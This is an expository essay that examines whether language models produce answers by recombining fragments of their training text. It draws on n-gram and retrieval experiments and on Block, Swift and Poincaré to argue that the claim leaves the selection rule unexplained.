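# Do language models answer by recombining their training text, and does saying so explain anything?

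## What does it mean to say that a language model recombines its training text?

Large language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar services. People use them to answer questions, translate, write software and work through mathematics. Developers built software that predicts text, then used an automatic procedure to adjust it on an enormous body of existing writing. Nobody wrote out the rules the programs use to do these tasks.

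One popular explanation of how language models answer, the recombination claim, is that a model has stored statistics on how pieces of its training text fit together, and that its answers are those pieces rearranged. People use this claim to argue, for instance, that a model can't produce anything new, or that its correct answers are luck. The usual reply is that nearly all rearrangements are gibberish, so the claim doesn't explain how the model finds a good one. Judging between the claim and this reply requires knowing what the claim means, which is harder to pin down than one might expect.

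### How a language model writes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "so long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "of" and "wasn't" very little. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but a twelve-word German title by Einstein splits into 27 tokens.

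A program that predicts can also write. Software draws one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the draw gave "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77 for the next position. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of such steps,

$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$,

where each $w$ is a token and each factor depends on everything before it. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw strays from the top candidate.

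Suppose someone types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window. The chat software puts the developer's standing instructions before the question and splits the whole text into tokens. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers (768 or 1,024 of them in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration), passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Charles" should have a high probability, or perhaps "The". The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If it draws "Charles", "Darwin" becomes the likely next token. This repeats until the software draws a special end marker.

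Pretraining first sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern the arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game from the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after each miss. The training software runs the model on real text and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "all", with a probability of 0.44, the penalty is about 0.8. For a token with a probability of 0.08, it would be about 2.5. The software then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this for trillions of tokens.

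Each passage slightly changes numbers that every other passage also changes, and no step of this procedure stores the passage itself. Enough of these changes can still leave a model able to reproduce some passages word for word. The combined effect of the changes depends on what helps prediction. Some arithmetic helps in guessing the word after "The square root of 4 is", and a fact about Virginia Woolf helps in guessing the name after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". According to Jurafsky and Martin, prediction yields answers because the training text contains a great many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a probable continuation of a question.

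A model that has only been pretrained may continue a request instead of answering it. When an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a reasonable guess about what comes next on a page of exercises. Post-training corrects this. Developers train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked, and then on problems with automatically checkable answers, where correct responses earn a reward. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models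 and more pretraining.

All of this is still token prediction, as Jurafsky and Martin stress. But that phrase describes only what goes into the model and what comes out, not how the model gets from one to the other. After "9 divided by 4, rounded up, is", a program that had stored the sentence and a program that did the division would both put most of their probability on "3". The recombination claim is about how a model arrives at its probabilities, so it does not follow from the fact that models predict tokens.

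### The stochastic parrot

The best-known statement of that further claim is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the computational linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"). The paper is mostly about the energy that large models consume, the prejudices in text from the web, and the harm that fluent text without an accountable author can do. In a passage on why readers find such text coherent, it describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, guided by probabilistic information about how those forms combine, and "without any reference to meaning".

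They knew that the models of 2021 were more than simple counting machines. The same passage contrasts older n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, with transformers, the network design behind current models, which use far more context and stay on topic for paragraphs. They argue that the reader supplies the apparent coherence, because people interpret language by automatically building a picture of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no speaker.

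"Haphazardly" is an odd word to use with "probabilistic information", since a draw in which "Charles" holds most of the probability is random in the way that a heavily loaded die is random. Bender has emphasized the haphazard side. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender told the audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball. A charitable reading is that pretraining never checks statements against the world, so any truth in the output is a by-product. That is a fair description of pretraining, but less so of post-training that rewards verified answers. The Magic 8 Ball is a poor comparison on either reading, because it gives one of its stock replies whatever the question, while a different book title in the question about Darwin would change the model's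 probabilities.

Two of the four authors returned to the phrase in 2026. In *Frequently Unasked Questions* (May 2026), Bender says that a model's output is usually a remix, and that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis. This is partly right, because we know without an experiment that developers trained these models to predict strings. But a description can be inaccurate, and people can check whether "remix" is accurate by comparing the output with the training text.

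In the essay *No, "AI" Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* (March 2026), Mitchell applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" to language models but not to the larger systems that companies build on top of them. On this account, a language model reuses smaller spans of text according to how probable they are as continuations, and is not made for verbatim playback. Mitchell argues for keeping the phrase on the grounds that people who see human-like output tend to assume human-like machinery produced it.

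The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The distinction matters because a correct answer from ChatGPT may rest on a web page the system has just fetched, in which case the answer is little evidence about the model alone. But some of what is new is in the model itself, since post-training changes its weights. And when a system calls a search engine or a calculator, the model produces the tokens that make up the call, so we still have to ask how it arrives at the right ones.

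### Several claims under one name

"Stochastic parrot" has travelled a long way from its original sentence. Someone who uses it today may be asserting any of the following.

- The model is a table of how often some tokens follow others. This is roughly true of an n-gram model. It is false of a transformer, whose context can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more combinations than any table could list.
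- The output consists of pieces of training text, joined statistically. This is the recombination claim.
- Whatever happens inside the model is not reasoning, however good the results, because reasoning takes a particular kind of process (explicit rules and symbols, on one view).
- The competence is shallow and will collapse on inputs unlike the training text.
- The model cannot revise a belief, because its weights stay fixed once training ends.
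- The model has only ever had words, and no contact with the things that words refer to.
- Language is a practice among beings who can answer for what they assert, and a program cannot.
- The model has no aims of its own, or no inner experience.

Very different evidence bears on these eight claims. Good performance on unfamiliar problems counts against the prediction of collapse, but it is irrelevant to the claim about answerability, which depends partly on what standing a society chooses to give a program. Because all eight share one name, a person can lose the argument about one and switch to another without either side noticing.

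The most important confusion here is between how a model produces an answer and whether it means anything by it. Bender and colleagues make claims about both in one sentence, but they argue for the second separately, on the grounds that training text contains only linguistic form and never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That argument would be just as strong if models built every sentence from scratch. Ordinary cases also show that either claim can be true without the other. A traveller who reads "Where is the station?" from a phrasebook copies an exact string and means it. A pocket calculator computes its results without recombining text, but few people would say it understands what the numbers are for. So evidence that models do not recombine text would not settle whether they mean anything, and proof that they mean nothing would not show that they copy.

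### The blurry picture

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, expressed the same suspicion by comparing ChatGPT to a compressed image. He began with a Xerox photocopier that saved memory by storing one copy of any patches that looked alike. Its copy of a house's floor plan was sharp, but it labelled all three rooms with the area of one, 14.13 square metres. Chiang then asked readers to imagine compressing the text of the web to one per cent of its size. The compressed version would keep statistical regularities instead of exact wording, so it could reconstruct the gist of a text but not quote it, and it would fill the gaps with plausible inventions, like the room labels. On this view, when ChatGPT describes losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it is interpolating, as an image program fills in a missing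 pixel from its neighbours.

The one per cent figure was close. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin. At two bytes per parameter and about four characters per token, the model takes up 0.8 terabytes and its training text roughly 60, a ratio of 1 to 75. The best lossless compression that Chiang mentions shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 115 megabytes, which would reduce the training text to about 7 terabytes. On these rough figures, the model could store at most about an eighth of the text word for word, even if it held nothing else, so most of what it draws on must be something other than stored sentences.

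Chiang saw that the comparison with compression has a weak point, because a file compressed far enough holds a method for producing its contents instead of the contents themselves. The smallest way to store a file of a million worked sums is probably to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which can reproduce every sum in the file and also do any sum that was never in it. Chiang answered that models had not got that far. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, was nearly always right on two-digit sums but right on only ten per cent of five-digit sums, apparently because it did not carry the one.

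That was reasonable evidence in 2023, but it no longer holds. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* put leading systems at or above expert level on standardised tests, including tests of graduate-level science, though they still failed at some basic tasks. Chiang had also said that the comparison would no longer apply if models produced text good enough to train new models on. Developers now increasingly use synthetic data in post-training, and models often rank responses, as people used to do. Chiang's condition is perhaps half met, since he was thinking of the large body of text used for pretraining, and some synthetic data comes from simulations and other programs that aren't language models.

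*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a blog post from the week after Chiang's essay, proposed a different kind of compression. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they might have written. In this account, training removes the randomness, as a juice factory removes water, and generation puts randomness back. A new sentence from such a model would be a fresh sample, to be judged by whether it is any good, whereas any departure from the original in a blurry JPEG is an error.

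### What counts as a fragment

People who say that a language model recombines its training text seldom say how big the pieces are or what they are made of. The blog post *What does it mean that AI is “remixing existing work”?* illustrates why size matters. A program that took one sentence each from Dickens, Shakespeare and Twain would be regurgitating, but one that took a single word from each would be doing what every user of English does.

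Besides varying in size, a piece of text can be something more abstract than a run of words. Suppose someone asks a model how many taxis nine people need if each taxi takes four, and it answers, "Three taxis: two would carry only eight people, and the ninth still needs a seat."

If the fragments are exact strings, the claim is that the model's sentence, or long stretches of it, occurs in the training text, and anyone with access to the text can search for it. The search gives a clear result for fifteen-word strings but becomes less informative as the strings get shorter. At one word it always succeeds, and the claim means only that the model writes in English, so anyone defending the claim has to specify a length.

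Fragments might instead be patterns with slots, such as "[number] taxis: [number] would carry only [number] people, and the [ordinal] still needs a seat". Many sentences on the web have this general shape, and pretraining quite plausibly leaves something like it in the weights. The claim is still testable, but testing it takes more work because someone has to specify in advance the patterns and what may fill them. It also explains less of the answer. If each of the four slots can take any number from one to twenty, there are 160,000 ways to fill the pattern, all of them grammatical enough, and only one answers the question.

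The method that picks out that one is to divide the number of people by the number of seats and round up. If methods and ideas also count as fragments, the answer is certainly a recombination, because many schoolbooks teach rounding up. By that standard, so is every correct answer to a routine question, whether a person or a model gives it. Only an answer whose method nobody had written down could count against this version of the claim, and a defender could break even that method into smaller familiar steps. The word "stitching" also no longer fits, because a program that divides numbers it has not processed together before is calculating. Chiang's imaginary calculator did the same, and the comparison to a blurry picture was supposed to rule that out.

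People arguing about recombination often switch between these senses. The claim sounds like a discovery because it suggests that models copy strings, but its defenders can answer counterexamples by saying that models recombine methods. Bender and colleagues' "sequences of linguistic forms" and Mitchell's "smaller spans" suggest strings, or at most patterns, while "remix" could refer to strings, patterns or methods.

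The 160,000 fillings are a small example of the relocation objection's point about text in general: there are far more bad combinations of fragments than good ones. An account that mentions only the fragments and the combining therefore leaves out the selection rule, meaning whatever determines which combination appears in a given context. On this objection, until someone explains that rule, the recombination claim only moves what needs explaining from the answer to the choice of combination.

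## What happens when text really is made by combining fragments?

People have been making new text out of pieces of old text since at least the 1940s, first by hand and later with software. The results range from near-gibberish to passages that readers preferred to those written by a language model. Much of the difference comes from how the person or program picks the next piece.

### Writing with a book and a random page

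*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) includes a series of sample texts that show how statistics alone can approach English. Letters drawn at random gave "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Letters drawn to match the frequencies of three-letter runs gave almost-words such as "PONDENOME" and "DEMONSTURES". Words drawn to match the frequencies of word pairs gave a passage that begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

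Shannon opened a book at random and copied a word, then turned to another page, read until he found that word, and copied the word after it. He repeated this with each new word, so he didn't need a table of word pairs. Every pair of neighbouring words in the passage came from existing text, so the recombination claim is literally true of it, with exact strings as the fragments. Each new fragment had to start with the last word written, and the random choice of page determined which one he used. Shannon noticed that such samples hold together over about twice the distance that the method takes into account, and that a ten-word stretch of this one was "not at all unreasonable". The passage as a whole doesn't develop a coherent point. He would have liked to try longer fragments, but that would have taken too much work.

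An n-gram model replaces the book with counts. Its estimate for the next token $w$ is

$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \dfrac{\text{count}(\text{context followed by } w)}{\text{count}(\text{context})}$,

where the context is the last $n-1$ tokens. Take a training text of just two sentences, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat ate the fish", and a model that looks back one word. "The" occurs four times. "Cat" follows it twice, and "dog" and "fish" once each, so their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. "Cat" comes before "ate" once and ends a sentence once, so each of those gets 1/2. Everything else has only one possible successor. Now consider two sentences that the training text does not contain, counting the start and the end of the sentence as steps:

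- "the dog chased the fish": $1 \times \tfrac14 \times 1 \times 1 \times \tfrac14 \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{16}$
- "the cat ate the cat": $1 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 1 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac{1}{16}$

A dog chasing a fish is plausible and a cat eating the cat is odd, but based on the counts, both sentences have a probability of 1/16, the same as the two real sentences. "The cat chased the dog" is as sensible as any of them, but its probability is zero because "chased" never follows "cat". Half the time, the model writes only "the cat" or "the fish" and stops.

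### Why longer fragments run out

The obvious way to reduce the nonsense is to give the model more context. With two words of context, it can write only four things, each with probability 1/4: the two training sentences, "the cat", and "the dog chased the cat ate the fish". On a text this small, three words of context are enough to make the model reproduce only the two training sentences.

A bigger training text delays this but can't prevent it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^5$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, different runs of five tokens. Only one run can start at each token, so a training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of them, or about one in 20 billion.

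This count overstates the problem, because most of those runs are ungrammatical and no one would need them. A fairer count includes only plausible continuations. Researchers can estimate how many there are from a model's perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty used in pretraining. Perplexity is effectively the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports perplexities on a varied collection of text that run from about 23 for the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to under 5 for the largest Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. Ten plausible continuations per token is a reasonable round estimate.

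If there are ten plausible tokens at each step, a given opening has 100,000 plausible five-token continuations, and a large training text might contain most of them. But it has $10^{20}$ plausible continuations of twenty tokens, roughly one sentence, and a training text of 15 trillion tokens can contain at most about one in seven million of those. (Shannon justified this way of counting by proving that long sequences from a source can be treated as $2^{HN}$ equally probable ones, where $N$ is the length and $H$ is the average information per symbol in bits. Ten options per token is about 3.3 bits.) There are about $10^{94}$ possible twenty-token sequences in total, so a random draw would produce a plausible one about once in $10^{74}$ tries. Plausible sentences are therefore too rare to find by chance, even though there are too many of them to store. Many of the $10^{20}$ plausible continuations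 would also be false, or irrelevant to a particular conversation.

A program can still build an unseen sentence out of five-token runs that it has seen. But if joining them requires a run it hasn't seen, the plain formula gives the next token a probability of zero. Because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a single zero makes the probability of the whole passage zero.

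Designers of n-gram models have two standard ways to handle runs of words that are missing from the training text. Backing off means dropping the earliest word of the context, and then the next, until the shortened run appears in the training text. Smoothing means taking a little probability away from the runs in the training text and spreading it over the missing ones. The crudest version adds one to every count. In the model of cats and dogs, "chased" then gets a probability of 1/9 after "cat", which makes "the cat chased the dog" possible, but "fish" and "cat" also get 1/9 after "cat". Better methods divide up the reserved probability mostly by using the counts of shorter runs, so like backing off, they make up for missing data on long contexts by ignoring part of the context.

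### The longest match on record

Older n-gram models used runs of at most about five tokens, because a table of longer runs would take too much storage. According to Liu and colleagues, a table of all the five-token runs in a 1.4-trillion-token text would fill 28 terabytes, and the size grows almost exponentially with the length of the run. Their infini-gram software instead stores the text with a sorted index of every position in it, and can count the occurrences of a run of any length in under 20 milliseconds. They indexed collections totaling 5 trillion tokens. To predict the next token, the software finds the longest run at the end of the current text that also occurs in the indexed collection, and counts which tokens followed it there.

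The test on human writing used a collection of 360 billion tokens, excluding documents that overlapped heavily with the test passages. The software gave more than half of the probability to the token that the person had actually written in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a five-token model. When the match was at least sixteen tokens long, counting the predicted one, the software's figure rose above 75 per cent. So a program that only looks up exact strings can predict much of ordinary prose. It was good at finishing stock phrases, names, and long words such as "hippopotamus", but not very good at facts, such as whose name should come next.

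For more than half of the tokens, the collection contained only one continuation of the longest match. In about a quarter of those cases, the person had written something else.

Predicting text is also easier than writing it. When Liu and colleagues mixed infini-gram's predictions with those of neural models, perplexity improved, even for the largest Llama 2 (from 4.59 to 4.21). But in preliminary trials of open-ended writing, the mixture sometimes made the results worse, because infini-gram can make "odd mistakes", such as choosing an irrelevant token, that send the text off topic. A prediction test probably hides much of this harm, since after every miss it supplies the word from the original text, while a program that is writing has to continue from its own mistake. Infini-gram picks fragments only by longest match, and the longest match may come from a document on an unrelated subject.

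N-gram models can do better than raw counts. In *What's in a Tree?* (2026), n-gram models with a hierarchical structure reach the estimated limit of what runs of up to about eight tokens can predict, far ahead of every other method in the comparison except large language models. But a model limited to such short runs can't use a question asked two paragraphs earlier.

### Matching a transformer with fragment rules

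Perhaps transformers also predict from short fragments and are just better at choosing which ones to use. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tests how far this is true. Nguyen trained a small transformer (160 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and drew up 378 rules for predicting the next token from the previous seven. Each rule keeps some of those tokens, ignores others, and treats others as blanks that any token can fill. It then predicts by counting what followed every matching passage in the training text. For each token in 100 unseen stories, Nguyen found the rule whose prediction was closest to the transformer's.

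The best rule and the transformer had the same top choice 78 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent with a different measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68 per cent. In one story, "climb" came after the words "Roxy loved to". The transformer's top choice for the next word was "play", as was the top choice of a rule that looked for a full stop, any word, and then "loved to".

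This is good evidence for one version of the recombination claim, because a rule with blanks is the kind of pattern a charitable defender of the claim has in mind. But Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the transformer's answer, and calls the result a description of the predictions rather than an explanation, because we can't tell from it beforehand which of the 378 rules will fit.

Agreement also depends on how the rule is chosen. A fixed rule that always used the longest match of up to seven tokens agreed with the transformer only 56.7 per cent of the time. Choosing the length of the match in hindsight, and changing nothing else, raised agreement to 65.6 per cent. Rules that skip tokens or leave blanks account for the rest of the rise to 78 per cent, and with so many rules to try, some of the matches may be coincidence.

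This study used simple data and models. Nguyen thinks the best models clearly go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. Two other findings support this view. During training, the transformer's predictions first moved closer to the short-context rules and then away from them, while continuing to approach the rules that used six or seven tokens. Model size seems to have a similar effect. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), the correlation between models' predictions and five-word statistics from Wikipedia falls from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

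Transformers are not especially good n-gram models. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) cites a proof that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but finds that when the probabilities are arbitrary, transformers learn them less well than a program that simply counts n-grams. If transformers mostly worked by keeping such statistics, one would expect them to be better at it.

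### Letting a network pick

Fragments do much better when a neural network chooses them. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, started with a trained transformer and ran it once more over its training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. At each position they saved the list of numbers with which the network represented the text so far, along with the word that came next. To predict a word in a new text, their system computes the same kind of list, finds the 1,024 saved lists closest to it, and lets their next words vote, with closer ones counting for more. It then mixes the vote with the network's own prediction:

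$p(w) = \lambda\, p_{\text{neighbours}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{network}}(w)$,

where $\lambda$, the weight on the vote, worked best at 0.25. Perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training.

One of their examples shows the network's role. A passage about a New Zealand rugby team of the 1880s breaks off after "a significant impact on the". The training text contained several passages with "impact on the", followed by words such as "district", "game" and "development". An n-gram model would have to treat these passages alike until it looked further back, where the wording no longer matches. The neighbour search gave a weight of 0.998 to a single passage, about the team's captain, and so to its next word, "development", which was correct. The network alone had given that word a probability of 0.124. When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed in ordinary n-gram predictions instead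 of neighbours, perplexity improved by only about 0.2.

This work gives some support to the recombination view. A network trained on 100 million tokens that could look things up in 3 billion tokens predicted better than a network trained on all 3 billion (a perplexity of 13.73 against 15.17), so stored text clearly helps. But storing text helped very little without a good way to choose from it. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a network until it could predict every word of its training text perfectly, and it predicted new text worse than the ordinary network did (a perplexity of 28.59 against 17.96).

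Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added neighbour search to newer models, including Llama 3 8B. It tended to help a little with tasks like judging whether a film review is favourable, and to hurt on questions that require several steps. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. Wikipedia has both facts, in different paragraphs, but the search returned only actors from *Stargate*. Geng and colleagues then changed the search so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. The score on a set of such two-step questions doubled, but only to about 50 per cent, so the system often failed to use the right answer even when the search supplied it.

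The neighbour method still writes one token at a time, but the system in *Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023) pastes in whole phrases. In the paper's example, it continues "The Dune film was released" with "in theaters on October 22, 2021 in the United States" from one document, then adds a phrase about the reviews from another. When no phrase fits, it can use any of 50,257 single tokens instead. Three graders compared its continuations of 100 Wikipedia passages with those of a fine-tuned GPT-2. They preferred the copying system's text in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-2's in 28 per cent.

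This program does almost exactly what the recombination claim describes, and it writes better than a small, old language model. Its pieces are short, though. With random sampling, 43 per cent of them were one token long and only 3 per cent were six. At each step the program had about 950,000 phrases to choose from on average, and it scored them with two neural networks. One, built on GPT-2, turns the text so far into a list of numbers. The other, built on Google's BERT, does the same for each phrase in its original context. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and a phrase with a higher total is more likely to be picked. Besides copying, then, the program needs two networks that have already learned a great deal about which words belong together. One of them is itself a language model, so the program can't explain how language models choose their words.

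Later versions confirm that both the fragments and the way they are chosen matter. *Retrieval is Accurate Generation* (2024), which also selects phrases from documents, raised accuracy on a set of science questions to 36 per cent, from 23 per cent for a standard language model. In *Flow of Spans* (2026), text quality improves with a larger store of text to copy from and with a larger network to process the text so far.

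Some current models have n-gram tables inside them. *NGM* (2026) lists several, including Engram and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *Memory Grafting* (2026) describes how Engram uses the last few tokens to look up rows in a table. There are far too many possible token sequences to give each its own row, so a formula assigns many sequences to the same one. The rows hold learned numbers, not text, and the network's state at that moment controls how much of them gets through. Engineers evidently find it useful to look up familiar phrases, but the network still determines when a phrase is relevant.

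### A table of every conversation

All of these programs have to handle text that their store doesn't cover. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a program whose store would cover anything typed to it. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence inspired by Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Under that definition, being intelligent means being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

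Block imagined a very large team of programmers writing down every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which at least one of them always talks sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that start with it, picks one at random, and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that start with those three lines, and so on. The machine would pass the test and might even be funny, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer had thought of every joke in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other, and who makes brilliant moves even though he may not be able to play chess.

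Nobody could build the table, because it would have to hold far more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block starts from an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes (arbitrarily, as he admits) that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and assumes that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives $10^{1500}$ conversations. A smaller table could store just one reply to each thing the judge might say, but it would still have to cover $10^{750}$ possible sequences of the judge's fifty remarks. Block replies that this doesn't matter to his argument, because a definition of intelligence fails if even an imaginary machine satisfies it and is plainly not intelligent.

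This argument against the definition seems right to anyone who shares the intuition about the toaster, but it is a much weaker argument against treating good answers as evidence of intelligence. Block's table wouldn't fit in the universe, so any real machine that gives sensible replies through a long and unpredictable conversation must be using a more compact method. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion in the number of possibilities. Block considers adding that to the definition as a condition. He answers that anyone who does so has conceded his main point, that what happens inside the machine matters as well as what comes out.

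"Something more economical" could still be a set of simple tricks. Block mentions a 200-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words like "father" and returning stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block suggests that a modest table combined with such tricks might do as well in the test as most people, since people get bored and ramble. A short chat on familiar topics is therefore poor evidence that a program does anything more. Long conversations and unfamiliar problems are better tests, because tables and tricks eventually fail to cover them.

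Block wrote that if people equip a machine with ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own and not its makers'. With a language model, who deserves the credit can change from one answer to the next. If the model repeats a joke from its training text, the credit goes to whoever wrote the joke, as it does to the programmers of Block's machine. But there is no earlier writer to credit when the model correctly adds two long numbers that nobody has ever added in print.

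## Does the explanation only move the mystery to the choosing?

The relocation objection to the recombination claim has five steps:

1. Of all the combinations of fragments that a model could produce in reply to a question, only a tiny share are good answers.
2. Models produce good answers far more often than random picking would.
3. So something determines which combination appears (the selection rule), and this accounts for the answers being good.
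4. "The model combines fragments of its training text" does not state that rule.
5. So the recombination claim does not explain why the answers are good. It only replaces the question of how a model answers well with the question of how it chooses well.

Saying that a model combines fragments doesn't specify how it chooses them. Suppose two models are asked how many taxis nine people need if each taxi takes four. One answers "three" and the other "two", and both give a fluent reason. Both have recombined familiar fragments, so recombining can't explain why only one of them is right.

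Good answers are rarer among the possible combinations when the fragments are shorter. If a model repeats a whole paragraph from a textbook, the textbook's author chose the words, but the model still has to pick that paragraph. Singling out one starting point in a training text of 15 trillion tokens means halving the options about 44 times, whereas singling out a sequence of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 means halving them about 312 times. Longer fragments therefore reduce the amount of selection needed but don't eliminate it.

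Bender's remark that a model's correct answers are "just by chance" would, if taken literally, contradict the second step. But someone guessing at random on a hundred four-option questions would get 80 or more right about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. Leading models score at expert level on standardised tests, so chance is not a serious explanation of their success.

### Swift's engine and Poincaré's sieve

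The objection is much older than language models. In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift has Gulliver visit an academy where a professor has built an engine for writing books, a wooden frame twenty feet square filled with small blocks that carry all the words of the local language in no particular order. Forty pupils turn iron handles to shuffle the blocks. Thirty-six of them then read the lines and, wherever they find three or four words that might form part of a sentence, dictate them to the other four. The professor has filled several large volumes with these scraps and plans to piece them together into a complete account of the arts and sciences. He promises that even an ignorant person could write philosophy this way "without the least assistance from genius or study".

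The pupils choose which of the frame's combinations to keep, and they can do this because they already know the language and can tell part of a sentence from a random row of words. The professor had also worked out the proportions of nouns, verbs and particles in books, so the engine had some statistics behind it, but no one could use those to decide which lines to keep.

In *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908), the mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical ideas, but most of them are of no interest. Inventing consists of making the few useful ones: "Invention is discernment, choice." He added that an inventor doesn't look over every combination, which would take more than a lifetime, and that useless ones hardly ever come to mind. He compared the inventor to an examiner who meets only the candidates who have already passed an earlier exam.

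He still had to explain the earlier exam. He considered the idea that an unconscious part of the mind has tact and judgement, but said he would hate to accept it. He preferred to think that the unconscious combines ideas blindly, and that a feeling for mathematical beauty lets only the elegant results through to consciousness. But he saw that the unconscious could hardly form every possible combination, and that if it formed a small random sample, the good one would probably not be in it. He tentatively suggested that days of conscious work beforehand set only certain ideas in motion. His explanation therefore required some choosing before the combining as well as after it.

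Jacques Hadamard, another mathematician, discussed this account in the 1940s and compared it with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that "it takes two to invent anything." Valéry meant two parts of one person, one that makes up combinations and one that recognises which of them matter. He thought genius was mostly the work of the second. Hadamard also rejected the idea that the unconscious offers up only good combinations, using what is essentially the relocation objection applied to people. Something would still have to eliminate the bad combinations, and calling it another part of the unconscious would only be a choice of words.

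A language model chooses its answer token by token, so nearly all the bad sentences never get written. This makes it closer to Poincaré's inventor, who avoids making useless combinations, than to Swift's engine or Valéry's pair. It doesn't produce thousands of sentences for something else to read. In a long answer, the choosing is spread over hundreds of small steps, and there may be no single place in the model to look for it.

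Poincaré thought the rules for choosing were too delicate to state ("felt rather than formulated"), and he couldn't imagine a sieve applying them mechanically. Training gets around this difficulty. The philosopher Robert Cummins points out in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* that people can train a neural network to do a task they have no idea how to do themselves, if they have enough examples of inputs with correct responses. Afterward, they may still not know how the network does it. Developers of language models likewise produced a selection rule without writing one down, so nobody can look it up.

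### Are the statistics the rule?

Defenders of the recombination claim can reply that they have stated the rule for choosing. In Bender and colleagues' description, probabilistic information guides the stitching, which defenders can take to mean that the model prefers whatever tends to come next in the training text. That is a real rule, and it almost fully explains how an n-gram model chooses. Anyone with the training text and enough time could work out such a model's probabilities by hand.

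But most long contexts never occurred in the training text. For those, the n-gram formula gives zero divided by zero, so something other than counts from that text has to supply the probabilities.

Suppose that nobody has ever written the question "How many taxis do 37 people need if each taxi takes five?" Now take three programs that all give the recorded answer to any question in the training text. When a question isn't there,

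- program A gives the number that most often follows the words "each taxi takes five";
- program B gives the most common answer to questions about taxis;
- program C divides the number of people by the number of seats and rounds up.

A might produce "four" and B "three", while C produces "eight", which is correct. All three match the training text on every question in it, so a training procedure that rewards good predictions of that text could in principle arrive at any of them. Even if we know that a model follows the statistics of its training text, we still don't know which of these programs it resembles. The reply leaves out the general method used for questions that aren't in the text, and good answers to those questions depend on that method.

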